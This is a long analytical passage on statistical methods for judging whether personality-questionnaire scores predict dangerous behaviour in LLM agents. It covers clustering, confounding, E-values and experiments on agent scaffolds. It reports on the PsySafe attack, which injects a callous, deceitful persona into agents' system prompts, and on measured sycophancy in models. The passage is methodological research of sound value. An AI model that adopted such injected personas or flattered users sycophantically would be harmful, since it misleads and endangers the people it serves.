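Suppose researchers write 40 role prompts, give the questionnaire once for each prompt, and then run each prompt 25 times, for a total of 1,000 runs. If the ICC for danger is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.5 = 13, and the effective sample size is 1,000 / 13, or about 77. Running each prompt 250 times would give them 10,000 runs but an effective sample size of just under 80, and no number of repeats could raise it above 40 / 0.5 = 80. Writing 40 more prompts would double the effective sample size.

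If the clusters are four frameworks with 250 runs each, and every run in a framework has the same trait score, even an ICC of 0.2 gives a design effect of 50.8. The effective sample size is then about 20, and a correlation of 0.41 has a p-value of about 0.07.

Trait scores normally vary within a framework, which makes the problem less severe. The design effect for the association between two variables is roughly

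1 + (m − 1) × ICC of the trait score × ICC of the danger

If only 5% of the variance in trait scores lies between the four frameworks, the design effect falls from 50.8 to about 3.5 and the effective sample size rises to about 290. Critics can therefore exaggerate when they claim that a study of four frameworks has only four observations. Whether they do depends on whether the evidence comes from differences between frameworks or between runs within the same framework. The formula covers only the extra random error from clustering, and it doesn't correct the bias that arises when the framework raises both the trait score and the danger.

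### Clustered errors in model evaluations

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applied these methods to language model evaluations. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. A model that misinterprets a passage is likely to get several of its questions wrong, so the questions aren't independent. The usual formula gave a standard error of 0.44 for a model's average score, while a formula that allows for the clusters gave 1.34, about three times as much. That is a design effect of about 9, so the 9,622 questions estimated the average only about as precisely as 1,000 independent ones would. On RACE-H, another reading test, clustering raised the standard error by only 10%.

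The clustered formula starts from the ordinary standard error and adds a term for each pair of observations in the same cluster:

SE²(clustered) = SE²(ordinary) + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here, s is the score on one question, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different questions from the same cluster. If scores in a cluster tend to fall on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If the scores are unrelated, the products roughly cancel out. An analyst doesn't need to know the ICC in advance. The same idea works for the slope in a regression of danger on trait score, and economists call the results cluster-robust standard errors.

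Another way to get clustered errors is the cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole clusters at random, with replacement, and recalculates the result each time. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, resampled prompts this way when ranking eight language models by how consistently they gave the same answer. The two worst models kept their ranks in 99% and 86% of the repetitions, but the middle four did so in only 27% to 48%. A table of the ranks alone would not have shown that the order of those four meant very little.

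Tasks form clusters too. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the random variation between runs of one task from the differences between tasks. With M tasks and N runs of each, the variance of an average danger rate is

(τ² + σ² / N) / M

where τ² is the variance of the tasks' true danger rates and σ² is the average variance of a single run around its task's rate. More runs per task reduce only the second term. Suppose a study has 200 tasks whose true danger rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. The standard error is 3.5 percentage points with one run per task and 2.2 points with ten, and it can't fall below 2.0 points without more tasks. Milletarì and Kundu add that no number of runs can correct an unrepresentative task mix.

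### Multilevel models

A multilevel model uses separate terms to estimate how much results vary across frameworks, tasks, base models and their combinations. It can handle missing combinations and unequal numbers of runs, and it pulls unreliable estimates towards the average. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) recommends using one to combine results from different tasks because it reduces the noise from tasks with few questions.

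Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied multilevel models to 30,859 runs from 22 agent benchmarks. They measured success rather than safety, but the statistical problem is the same. They asked how reliably a benchmark ranks base models when the ranking is supposed to hold for other frameworks too. In a simplified form, their measure is

reliability = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × task) / tasks + V(model × framework) / frameworks + V(rest) / (tasks × frameworks)]

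Each V is a variance. V(model × framework), for example, measures how much the differences between models change from one framework to another. As the number of tasks grows, the terms divided by it shrink toward zero, but the model × framework term does not. If V(model × framework) equals V(model) and there are two frameworks, reliability cannot exceed 1 / (1 + ½) ≈ 0.67.

The nine benchmarks in Hardy and colleagues' main dataset each had only two or three frameworks. They found that even an infinite number of similar tasks would increase the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.097. Rankings of specific model-framework pairs were already very reliable, at 0.94 to 0.99. The same data can thus be excellent evidence about the systems that researchers ran but weak evidence about what would happen in a different framework.

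Using a multilevel model doesn't remove this limit. When data are sparse, the estimates depend heavily on the analyst's assumptions about how much frameworks vary. The software will still produce estimates, but Hardy and colleagues warn that such assumptions can't replace missing comparisons.

### The limit with four frameworks

Cluster-robust standard errors also become unreliable when there are few clusters, because they rely on estimating the variation between clusters from a handful of examples. With four frameworks, it is more honest to analyse the four framework averages and accept how little they can show. In the usual test, the p-value for a correlation between four pairs of averages is exactly 1 − |r|, so the correlation must exceed 0.95 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level.

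A permutation test avoids the bell-curve assumption behind that calculation. The analyst keeps the frameworks' trait scores in place, reassigns their danger rates in every possible order, and counts how often the correlation is at least as strong as the observed one. Four danger rates have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orders. If the analyst uses ranks, two of those orders are equally extreme, one with perfect agreement and one with perfect disagreement, so the smallest two-sided p-value is 2/24, or about 0.08. Doubling the one-sided p-value from a test on the averages gives the same limit. With only four frameworks, neither method can reach the conventional 0.05 threshold, no matter how many times each framework is run.

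Across the four framework averages in *PsySafe*, the correlation was −0.61. Eight of the 24 possible orders give a correlation at least that strong in either direction, so the p-value is 0.33. The apparent tendency for higher-scoring frameworks to be safer could easily be a chance result of which four frameworks were in the study.

Adding frameworks quickly lowers the smallest possible two-sided p-value, which is 2/120 (0.017) with five frameworks and 2/720 (0.003) with six. But researchers tend to pick well-known frameworks that borrow ideas from one another, so six frameworks may amount to fewer than six independent examples.

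If the question is only whether higher-scoring *runs* are more dangerous within these four frameworks, the analyst can shuffle the danger labels among runs that share a framework, an attack condition and a task. This preserves the differences between frameworks and allows far more than 24 arrangements. It requires several runs of each task under the same framework and attack condition, because a single run has no other run to swap labels with.

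### Choosing among many analyses

A study of agent traits can test many correlations. The dark triad questionnaire gives a total score and three partial scores, and each can be compared with two danger rates. The researchers can analyze all four frameworks together or any one of them, all three attack conditions or any one, and both kinds of task or either one. That makes 4 × 2 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 480 analyses. If none of the associations existed and every other assumption held, about 24 of the analyses would have p-values below 0.05. Researchers who reported only the most striking few could make chance results look convincing.

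There is no reason to suspect this of Zhang and colleagues, since correlating the total score across all four frameworks is the most obvious choice. But even an obvious choice can affect the result. In the re-analysis of their averages, switching from one danger rate to the other changed the sign of an adjusted correlation. Sarkar found that switching between two equally defensible rules for merging repeated rounds of testing changed the results for four of the eight models.

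Wasserstein and Lazar ask researchers to disclose how many hypotheses they explored, every analysis they ran and every p-value they computed. This matters more in studies of language models than in studies of people, because a researcher can try twenty prompt wordings in an afternoon without recruiting new volunteers for each one.

One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 480 tests, a threshold of 0.05 becomes about 0.0001. A less strict method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among the reported ones. For a rate of 5%, the analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than 0.05 × (its position in the list) / (the number of tests), and reports that result and all those before it. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model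 research in psychology* (2025) recommends this method for exploratory analyses if their number is fixed. For open-ended exploration, it recommends giving estimates and confidence intervals without claims of significance.

Preregistration is a stronger remedy. Before collecting data, the researchers publish a dated plan that specifies the trait score, the outcome, the number of runs, the rules for excluding runs and the main analysis. Readers can then check whether the reported analysis matches the plan. The researchers may still explore the data if they label those results as exploratory.

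When several analyses are defensible, researchers can also run all of them and plot a specification curve, which shows the estimates in order of size, with a grid below that marks the choices behind each one. Even with only a few analyses, the estimates for the *PsySafe* averages would range from −0.25 to 0.78, and the grid would show that most of that spread comes from whether the analysis adjusts for the attack.

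None of these methods deals with confounding. The p-value in the two-framework example would remain significant after correction for as many tests as anyone could run, and preregistration would not make it any less misleading. A specification curve can even make the result look more robust than it is, because a hundred analyses that all fail to adjust for the framework will tend to agree.

### Testing for a negligible association

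As Greenland and colleagues point out, a large p-value doesn't show that there is no association, because the data may fit other hypotheses even better. A developer who wants to claim that a trait is irrelevant to safety needs an equivalence test.

The researchers first choose the largest correlation they would consider too small to matter, such as 0.1 in either direction. They then test two hypotheses, that the true correlation is 0.1 or more and that it is −0.1 or less. If they reject both at the 5% level, they conclude that the correlation is negligible. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −0.1 and 0.1.

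The fully adjusted correlation of 0.07 between trait score and process danger rate in the 24 cells fails this test badly. Even if we treat the cells as independent, the 90% interval runs from about −0.37 to 0.48, so the cell averages are compatible with anything from a moderate negative association to a fairly strong positive one.

Showing that an association is negligible takes a lot of data. If the true correlation is zero, researchers need about 850 independent observations for an 80% chance of passing an equivalence test with a margin of 0.1. With a design effect of 13, they need about 11,000 runs. They must also choose the margin in advance, since almost any result will pass if the margin is wide enough.

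### How strong a confounder must be

In 2017 Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding proposed the E-value, which measures how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain an association. Its formula uses a risk ratio, which here is the danger rate of high-score runs divided by that of low-score runs.

A confounder has two links. Let R₁ be how many times more common it is among high-score runs than among low-score ones, and let R₂ be how many times it multiplies the danger. The largest risk ratio that it could create by itself is the bias factor:

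B = R₁R₂ / (R₁ + R₂ − 1)

The E-value is the strength that both links would need, if they were equally strong, for B to match the observed risk ratio RR. Solving for it gives

E = RR + √[RR × (RR − 1)]

In the two-framework example, the pooled danger rates are 46% and 14%, so the risk ratio is 3.29 and the E-value is 6.0. To explain the whole association, an unmeasured confounder linked equally strongly to score and danger would have to be six times as common among high-score runs and multiply the danger rate by six. In many medical studies that would be reassuring, because few unknown risk factors are that strong.

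But in this example we know the confounder is the framework. Framework B supplies 90% of the high-score runs and 10% of the low-score ones, so R₁ is 9. Its danger rate is 50%, compared with 10% in framework A, so R₂ is 5. The bias factor is 45 / 13 = 3.46, which is more than 3.29, so the framework can explain the whole association. R₂ is less than 6, but R₁ is large enough to make up for it.

The same calculation works for the attack in *PsySafe*. If we divide the 24 cells at a trait score of 60, the average process danger rate is 77% in the ten high-scoring cells and 44% in the fourteen low-scoring ones. The risk ratio is 1.75 and the E-value is 2.9. All of the high-scoring cells were under attack, compared with six of the fourteen low-scoring ones, so R₁ is 2.3. Among the low-scoring cells, the danger rate was ten times as high with an attack as without one. The resulting bias factor is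 about 2.1, which is larger than the risk ratio, so the attack is strong enough to explain the association. Among the attacked cells, the average danger rate was higher in the low-scoring ones (91%) than in the high-scoring ones (77%).

The E-value is computed from the risk ratio alone, so judging whether a strong confounder exists takes knowledge of the subject. A risk ratio of 6 would be extraordinary for most things that affect human health, but changing an agent's framework or inserting an attack can easily multiply its danger rate by that much. An E-value of 6 should therefore reassure readers much less in a study of agents than in a study of diet.

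### The best case for p-values

Some researchers have concluded that p-values do more harm than good, and the journal *Basic and Applied Social Psychology* has banned them. The ASA's statement instead calls the p-value useful but often misused, and notes that alternatives such as confidence intervals and Bayesian methods also depend on assumptions. If 1,000 pooled runs give a correlation of 0.41, the 95% confidence interval of 0.36 to 0.46 would mislead readers just as much as the p-value.

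P-values are most useful as a guard against reading too much into a correlation. In *PsySafe*, for example, the correlation of 0.59 among the nine base models on safe tasks has a p-value of about 0.09 even if we treat the models as independent, so it could quite easily be chance.

Greenland and colleagues also report the argument that some misreadings of p-values do little harm in tightly controlled experiments, where careful design makes the assumptions other than the tested hypothesis true. Agents are unusually suitable for such experiments because experiments on people rarely allow so much control. If researchers assign role prompts at random, use the same tasks for every prompt and analyse the data by prompt, the hypothesis of no effect is almost the only assumption in the statistical model that could be wrong. A small p-value is then good evidence that the prompts affect behaviour.

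The most important information to report with a p-value from pooled runs is the number of units at every level (frameworks, base models, prompts, tasks and runs) and the level at which the analyst clustered the errors. Miller suggests reporting the number of clusters next to the number of questions. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) also recommends reporting effect sizes and justifying the number of times each experiment was repeated. Estimates with confidence intervals help readers too. According to the review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, people make fewer mistakes with confidence intervals than with significance tests, though many still overstate how certain an interval is.

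For the two-framework example, a good report would state that high-score runs were 32 percentage points more dangerous in the pooled data (95% interval 28 to 36), but that the average difference within frameworks was zero (95% interval −6 to 6). It would also state that each framework had 1,000 runs and that nine-tenths of the high-score runs came from framework B. Readers could then see that the frameworks were responsible for the pooled difference, which they could not see from "r = 0.35, p < 0.001" alone.

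## Whether trait scores predict behaviour when the model is held fixed

Researchers can rule out differences between frameworks and base models as an explanation for their results by giving one language model a questionnaire and a task many times, and comparing the model only with itself. The recent studies that do this test single models, not multi-agent frameworks, and none compares dark triad scores with dangerous outputs. They are still relevant to *PsySafe* because its conclusions assume that an agent's answers about itself indicate how it will behave.

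### Broad personality traits

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave two questionnaires to 12 language models trained to follow instructions. One measures the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), and the other measures self-regulation, or how well someone controls their own behaviour.

The models also did tasks adapted from psychology experiments. In a card game, they chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, after being told that good cards earned points and bad ones lost them. In a test of sycophancy, they answered a moral dilemma, then were given it again with a user's opposing opinion and could change their answer. Other tasks measured stereotyped associations and how honestly a model reports its own confidence. Each model went through everything 27 times, with three repeats for each combination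 of three system prompts and three temperatures (settings that control how random the output is).

For each model and task, Han and colleagues fitted a mixed-effects model that accounts for differences between prompts and temperatures. About 24% of the associations between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the direction expected from research on people, which is close to the 50% that chance would produce.

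The 52% is good evidence that we can't interpret a model's scores as we would a person's, but the scores may still contain information. If there were no associations, only about 5% should have been significant. Some models may have real associations that differ from those in people, and an operator could use these in a warning score if they were stable. Or the p-values may be too small, since three prompts and three temperatures are very few for estimating how much results vary between them.

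Larger models did somewhat better. In the smaller LLaMA and Qwen models, 43% to 50% of all associations were in the human direction, compared with 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen 235B. Only Qwen 235B was clearly above 50%. With twelve models, there is about a one-in-four chance that at least one would do this well by luck.

Han and colleagues also tried to change the traits by telling the models to adopt an agreeable persona. They then used a logistic regression to estimate how well the scores identified the runs with this persona. The coefficient for self-reported agreeableness was 3.95, so a score one standard deviation higher multiplied the odds that a run had the persona by about 52. In people, agreeableness tends to go with sycophancy, but the coefficient for sycophancy was only 0.03 (p = 0.67), which multiplies the odds by 1.03.

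The sycophancy coefficient ranged from −0.05 to 0.32 across three ways of writing the persona, and at least one was significant, so it would be too strong to conclude that there was no effect. The result was clearer for a persona with high self-regulation. It raised self-reported self-regulation under all three methods, but risk-taking in the card game did not reliably differ from the default under any of them.

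In *PsySafe*, by contrast, removing the dark character from the attack text lowered both the trait score and the process danger rate. The difference may arise because the attack text instructs agents to answer as a callous and deceitful character, whereas Han and colleagues built their personas from trait keywords. A model can easily describe itself as "agreeable", for example, without applying that trait to a moral dilemma.

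### Intentions for a specific task

Even in people, broad traits predict specific actions poorly, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. Kocielnik and colleagues, who include all the researchers from the earlier study, therefore compared the Big Five with questions based on the Theory of Planned Behavior. According to this theory, people's attitude to an action, the social pressure they feel and their sense of control over the action shape their intention, which predicts what they do. In people, intentions and actions correlate at about 0.47.

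The two kinds of question are worded very differently. A Big Five question might ask whether the model is generally cautious, while a question about intentions asks whether it plans to turn over cards carefully in this game.

When 11 models answered the questions and did the task in the same conversation, their answers about specific behaviour had an average within-model correlation of 0.40 with their behaviour on the honesty, sycophancy and card tasks. For the Big Five, the highest average correlation on any of these tasks was 0.07. Three of the 88 correlations between a Big Five trait and a task were significant, and chance alone would produce about four.

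The correlation for an individual task depends on which questions one picks. Sycophancy correlated at 0.47 with stated intention but only 0.19 with felt social pressure, the measure the researchers had considered most relevant to that task.

The comparison also favoured the specific questions, which came in two versions for each task, one for each of two policies. For sycophancy, one version asked about exercising independent judgement and the other about deferring to others when uncertain. The behaviour score measured how well the model's action fitted the policy in question. The Big Five questionnaire had only one version, so its scores varied only with the system prompt and the sampling settings. Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge this asymmetry and argue that the specific questions' tie to a target behaviour is the feature they were testing. Still, some of the gap between 0.40 and 0.07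 may come from having two contrasting versions.

A correlation within one model can also be a pooled correlation, because each one combined 27 settings with two versions. On every task except the card game, the observations formed two clusters, one for each version, and the correlation mostly reflected the gap between the clusters.

To check this, Kocielnik and colleagues paired the versions and tested whether larger changes in the self-report went with larger changes in behaviour. The correlation rose from 0.22 to 0.46 in the card game but fell from 0.47 to −0.02 for sycophancy. It became negative for honesty, but the researchers do not consider that result interpretable because the two honesty policies are not opposites. The card game has the best evidence that behaviour follows the strength of the stated intention, although its original correlation was the weakest of the three. The sycophancy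 result looks more like an effect of the questionnaire's wording.

### Moving the task to a new conversation

An operator who tests an agent before using it usually gives it the real task in a new conversation. Kocielnik and colleagues tried this with the same system prompt and sampling settings, but without the questionnaire in the model's context during the task. The last two columns of the table show how well the self-reports and the behaviour from one arrangement correlated with those from the other.

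| Task | Correlation in one conversation | Correlation in separate conversations | Consistency of self-report | Consistency of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Stereotyped associations | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

When the model was held fixed, most of the correlation for honesty remained, but the one for sycophancy disappeared. The negative correlation for stereotypes hardly changed. Models endorsed unbiased sorting more than sorting by intuition, but they gave stereotyped answers whichever policy the questionnaire had described.

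Kocielnik and colleagues explain these results with two mechanisms. In common-cause coupling, a stable state of the model, formed in training, shapes both the self-report and the behaviour, so the correlation can persist across separate conversations. In context priming, the questionnaire is still in the prompt when the model acts, and the model adjusts its behaviour to fit, so the correlation depends on the questionnaire remaining there.

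Sycophancy is the clearest case of priming. The models almost never changed their answers to agree with the user after the questions about independent judgement, but they did so 43% of the time after the questions about deferring and 55% of the time with no questionnaire in the context. A safety team that tested a model only after the questions about independent judgement would wrongly conclude that it was not sycophantic in ordinary conversations, which include no questionnaire.

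Even a questionnaire that doesn't mention the task can change behaviour. When the models could see the Big Five questions, their rate of sycophancy was 17% rather than 55%, but they took more risk in the card task, turning over an average of 13.2 cards rather than 8.9.

The consistency figures also limit how strong these correlations could be. In classical test theory, the correlation between two measures can't exceed, in absolute value,

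√(reliability of the self-report × reliability of the behaviour)

If we treat the consistency figures as reliabilities, the limit on the correlation is 0.60 for honesty, 0.71 for stereotypes and 0.31 for the card game. The observed correlations of 0.53 and −0.66 are close in size to the first two limits, so these questions did almost as well as their consistency allowed. More reliable questions could do better, since a perfectly reliable self-report would raise the limit to 0.67 for honesty and 0.99 for stereotypes. This calculation is rough, because the questionnaire had already altered the behaviour in one of the two arrangements. For sycophancy, several models had strongly negative consistency, so their behaviour reversed systematically rather than varying at random.

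The averages also hide large differences between models. When all four tasks are pooled, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and LLaMA 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation in separate conversations. The average of 0.53 for honesty comes mainly from three models with correlations above 0.85, while seven others had correlations of 0.15 or below. The correlation for Qwen 235B, which had the best result in the earlier study, fell from 0.72 in one conversation to −0.14 in separate ones.

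### When the attack text stays in the prompt

In *PsySafe*'s strongest attack, the hostile text is in each agent's system prompt, so it is present during both the questionnaire and the task. Neither mechanism describes this situation exactly.

All the agents in *PsySafe*'s main comparison had the same base model, so a stable state formed in training can't by itself explain the differences between runs. The attack text does differ between runs, and it would remain a common cause of trait scores and behaviour even if the task were moved to a new conversation that started with the same text.

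There is good evidence that the prompt can dominate a dark triad score. Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026), in *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, scored seven models by their choices in about 1,000 described situations per trait. When the prompt told the models to project a ruthless profile in an assessment for a leadership job, most of their scores for Machiavellianism and narcissism rose by more than 70 percentage points. Merely describing an assessment for a job at a psychological treatment centre lowered most of the scores. Popa and colleagues did not give the models a separate task, so their results don't show whether behaviour would have changed too.

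If the agents' questionnaire answers also stayed in context, priming could add to the effect of the attack text. An agent whose answers described it as lacking remorse might go on to act that way. Questions about manipulation could also have the opposite effect, by triggering behaviour the model learned in safety training. Either way, the study would measure how agents behave just after a personality test, rather than in normal use.

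The different explanations predict different results:

| Source of the correlation | Task in a new conversation, same attack text | Only runs with the same attack text |
|---|---|---|
| The attack text changes both the score and the behaviour | Remains | Disappears |
| The questionnaire in view changes the behaviour | Disappears | May remain |
| Agents with the same attack text differ in disposition | Remains | Remains |

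For someone who already knows whether there is an attack and can't keep the questionnaire in view, the trait score would be useful only if it reflected a difference in disposition. The *PsySafe* averages aren't enough to determine which explanation is right, because the fully adjusted correlation in the re-analysis depended heavily on which danger rate was used.

Having the same text in both conversations doesn't always produce a correlation. Kocielnik and colleagues also gave the models 30 character descriptions, each present during both the questionnaire and the task. The self-reports generally became more consistent between conversations, but none of the models that had lacked a clear correlation between self-report and behaviour gained one. For honesty, the average correlation fell from 0.53 to 0.38. A persona that changes how a model describes itself therefore doesn't necessarily change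 what the model does. However, these were ordinary characters who differed in occupation, background and personality, and a text that demands harmful conduct may well have a stronger effect on behaviour.

### Self-reports and advice in 25 models

In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) matched self-reports to behaviour even more closely. They reworded statements from questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness as claims about the advice a model gives. They then turned each statement into realistic requests for advice, each with two possible recommendations, one that fits the statement and one that contradicts it. In one request, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland but hasn't checked their savings or work schedule.

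Three people checked that each request tested its statement, and ten others chose the better option. The final set had 2,262 requests. Each of 25 models answered every request 20 times in its own words and was told to recommend exactly one option. To compare the answers with self-reports, Taubenfeld and colleagues used only the requests on which fewer than 70% of people agreed, because a model might reasonably depart from its general tendency when one option is clearly right.

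All 25 models rated themselves below the midpoint for impulsiveness, but most recommended the impulsive option more than half the time. This does not prove that the scores fail to predict behaviour. How often a model recommends the impulsive option depends on how tempting the requests make it, and a badly calibrated score can still rank models correctly.

More seriously, models that rated themselves higher on a trait often did not show more of it in their advice. Within individual models, stronger agreement with a statement did not reliably go with advice that fitted it, and for several traits the trend was negative. Taubenfeld and colleagues present these comparisons as plots rather than correlation coefficients, so we can't compare their results with the 0.40 for specific intentions. They studied advice to users, which may differ from what a model does when it carries out a task itself.

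### Poor predictors or the wrong traits

Big Five scores may have failed to predict behaviour because self-reports are a poor guide to what language models do, or self-reports may be a reasonable guide and the Big Five questions may have asked about the wrong behaviour.

The results for specific intentions are the main support for the second explanation. If models' self-reports were unrelated to their behaviour, it would be odd for the correlations on honesty to hold across conversations and come close to the limit set by their consistency. The Big Five results are also compatible with weak associations like those found in people. For neuroticism and risk-taking in the card game, the 95% interval ran from −0.10 to 0.15, which is too wide to show that the association is negligible.

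An unreliable questionnaire alone doesn't explain why the Big Five failed to predict behaviour within models. When only the system prompt and sampling settings varied, a model's openness scores in matched conversations had a correlation of 0.01, so the differences between them were almost pure noise and couldn't have predicted anything. With the character descriptions, the correlation rose to 0.61, but the Big Five still didn't predict behaviour within models.

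Two results suggest that the choice of traits is not the only reason self-reports predict behaviour poorly. In the advice study, self-reports did badly even though the statements closely matched the requests, and the sycophancy correlation disappeared in a new conversation. Broad trait scores seem to be poor predictors of what a given model will do in a given run. Specific questions do better, but partly because of how the questionnaire is worded and because it is left in the conversation.

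Broad traits may still distinguish one model from another. Kocielnik and colleagues used Mundlak's regression model to separate differences within each AI model from differences between models. For the Big Five, all the within-model slopes were close to zero (at most 0.05 in standardized units), but models with higher average neuroticism took less risk in the card game, with a between-model slope of 0.63. The study included only 11 models, and another significant between-model slope, for openness and stereotypes, went against the researchers' expectations. If the neuroticism result replicates, a developer might use the questionnaire to choose a cautious model, but not to predict which of that model's runs will be risky.

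The dark triad questionnaire in *PsySafe* is closer to the Big Five than to questions about specific behaviour, because it asks about general tendencies such as lack of remorse rather than whether an agent would write malware for a user who requested it. Researchers should therefore not expect its total score to separate dangerous from safe runs of the same framework without direct evidence.

An agent's trait score might also go out of date during a multi-agent run. An agent that answered the questionnaire before the others had sent any messages would be acting on a very different prompt by the third round. Those messages could plausibly affect its behaviour about as much as having a Big Five questionnaire in the conversation, which changed the rate of sycophancy by 38 percentage points.

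## Experiments that set the framework, the trait and the task

An experiment can remove common causes that adjustment misses, because the researchers decide which condition each run gets.

### Assignment and crossing

Suppose researchers flip a coin before each run to decide whether the agents get a hostile role prompt or a neutral one. Nothing that makes a run dangerous can affect the coin, so the prompt and the danger have no common cause. Let Z be the prompt, and let D(z) be the outcome that the run would have had with prompt z. Then

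D(z) ⊥ Z

This is VanderWeele and Shpitser's condition for no confounding, with no variables held constant. Difficult tasks will be about equally common with both prompts, and so will undiscovered causes of danger. Confidence intervals allow for the chance differences that remain.

Assigning a variable protects against confounding only for that variable. In *PsySafe*, Zhang and colleagues assigned the attack, so differences in danger between the attack conditions are effects of the attack. They didn't assign the trait scores, which came from the agents' own answers, so the pooled correlation of 0.41 is still observational.

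Researchers can restart a model and give it the same task under every condition, whereas a patient can't have the same illness twice, once with a drug and once without. This is better than randomly assigning tasks to conditions because it also removes chance differences in task difficulty.

Frameworks and tasks are "crossed" if every framework attempts every task. Suppose framework A gets only easy tasks and gives dangerous outputs in 10% of runs, while framework B gets only hard tasks and does so in 40%. The 30-point gap could come from the frameworks, the tasks or any mixture of the two. The failure data that Cemri and colleagues collected have the same problem. If both frameworks attempt both kinds of task, the rates might be 10% on easy tasks and 30% on hard ones for A, and 20% and 40% for B. The framework then accounts for 10 points of the gap and the difficulty for 20. If B's rate on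 hard tasks were 60% instead, the framework would make a difference of 10 points on easy tasks and 30 on hard ones. Statisticians call this an interaction, and it can't be detected in the uncrossed data.

### Six models in four configurations

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested every combination of six language models, four ways of running them and four safety benchmarks. In the simplest configuration, the model answers the question directly. In ReAct, it alternates between reasoning and using simple tools, such as a calculator. In the multi-agent configuration, a critic (the same model with different instructions) checks the answer for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false content, and the model may then revise it once. In map-reduce, the model splits the question into sub-questions, "workers" answer them separately, and a final call combines their answers.

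The benchmarks test social bias (BBQ), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), refusals of harmless and harmful requests (XSTest and OR-Bench combined), and sycophancy. They contain 2,617 items, so the full design has 6 × 4 × 2,617 = 62,808 responses. Gringras analysed 60,112 of these. Of the 2,696 excluded, 2,000 were sycophancy responses that came from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro. Providers may run a different model from the one requested, so researchers need to check their logs.

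| Configuration | Safe responses | Change from direct answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 75.9% | | |
| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 points | −1.2 to −0.2 |
| Multi-agent with critic | 75.0% | −0.8 points | −1.5 to −0.2 |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 points | −8.1 to −6.4 |

The effects of ReAct and the critic are statistically significant but negligible according to an equivalence test with a preregistered margin of 2 points. Map-reduce produced about one more unsafe response for every 14 questions. Claude Opus 4.6 built much of the test software and was also one of the models tested, which could have biased the results in its favour. Excluding Opus reduces the map-reduce effect to 5.6 points.

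The critic had a small effect on average but larger effects on some sets of questions. It lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on BBQ questions whose passage contains the answer, and raised accuracy by 4.1 points on TruthfulQA. An operator whose agents answer questions about people would be wrong to conclude from the average that a critic makes no difference.

The effect of map-reduce varied even more between models on the sycophancy benchmark. The average share of non-sycophantic answers barely changed, from 33.8% to 34.2%. But the share fell by 16.8 points for Opus 4.6, from 49.0% to 32.2%, and rose by 18.8 points for Llama 4 Maverick, from 11.0% to 29.8%. Llama 4's share may have risen partly because it had little room to fall. Under map-reduce, the gap between the best and worst models shrank from 38 points to 16.

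Gringras looked for an explanation in the sub-questions. When they mentioned the user's politics, values or stated opinions, 74.6% of the final answers were sycophantic, compared with 60.3% otherwise. This comparison is observational, even though the data come from an experiment, because the models wrote the sub-questions. A question that makes the user's politics prominent might make both the mention and a sycophantic answer more likely.

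The benchmark explained 15.1% of the variance in outcomes, and the configuration only 0.5%. Frameworks can still matter despite this small share, because when each outcome is either safe or unsafe, most of the variance is between individual responses. The four pooled rates in the table include the 7.3-point fall, yet they imply a share of only about 0.4%. Effects that cancel out, like those for Opus and Llama 4, add nothing to the configuration's share. The benchmark's share partly reflects how strict each test is, since direct answers scored 90.8% on BBQ and 33.8% on sycophancy.

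### Lost answer options

Map-reduce lowered scores most on two multiple-choice benchmarks. TruthfulQA accuracy fell from 83.5% to 64.2%, and BBQ had about one more wrong answer for every 12 questions. On the refusal benchmark, which has no answer options, the score rose by 8.4 points. Three-quarters of the requests in that benchmark are harmless, so a model can raise its score by refusing less, even if it also complies with more harmful requests. GPT-5.2 refused fewer harmless requests under map-reduce (37.1%, down from 57.1%), but Llama 4 also refused fewer harmful ones (83.2%, down from 94.4%).

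The model seems to drop the answer options when it splits the question. Gringras recorded the inputs in 150 map-reduce runs. Option markers appeared in 75 of the original questions and in 75 inputs to the final call, but in only 8 of the 423 inputs to workers. The workers were therefore mostly answering open-ended questions, and the final call had to match their answers to options they had not seen.

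To test this explanation, Gringras added the options to every worker's prompt and ran five models on the same 200 questions, half from BBQ and half from TruthfulQA.

| Model | Safe answers: direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
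| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Lost options may account for nearly all of the loss in Opus, but apparently none of it in Llama 4. The new prompts also told the workers to consider the options, so that instruction could have contributed to the recovery.

In another experiment, Gringras used three workers and a final call but gave each of them the whole question. Of 1,100 multiple-choice answers, 772 were safe or correct, the same number as with direct answers. The extra calls therefore did no measurable harm overall when no information was lost.

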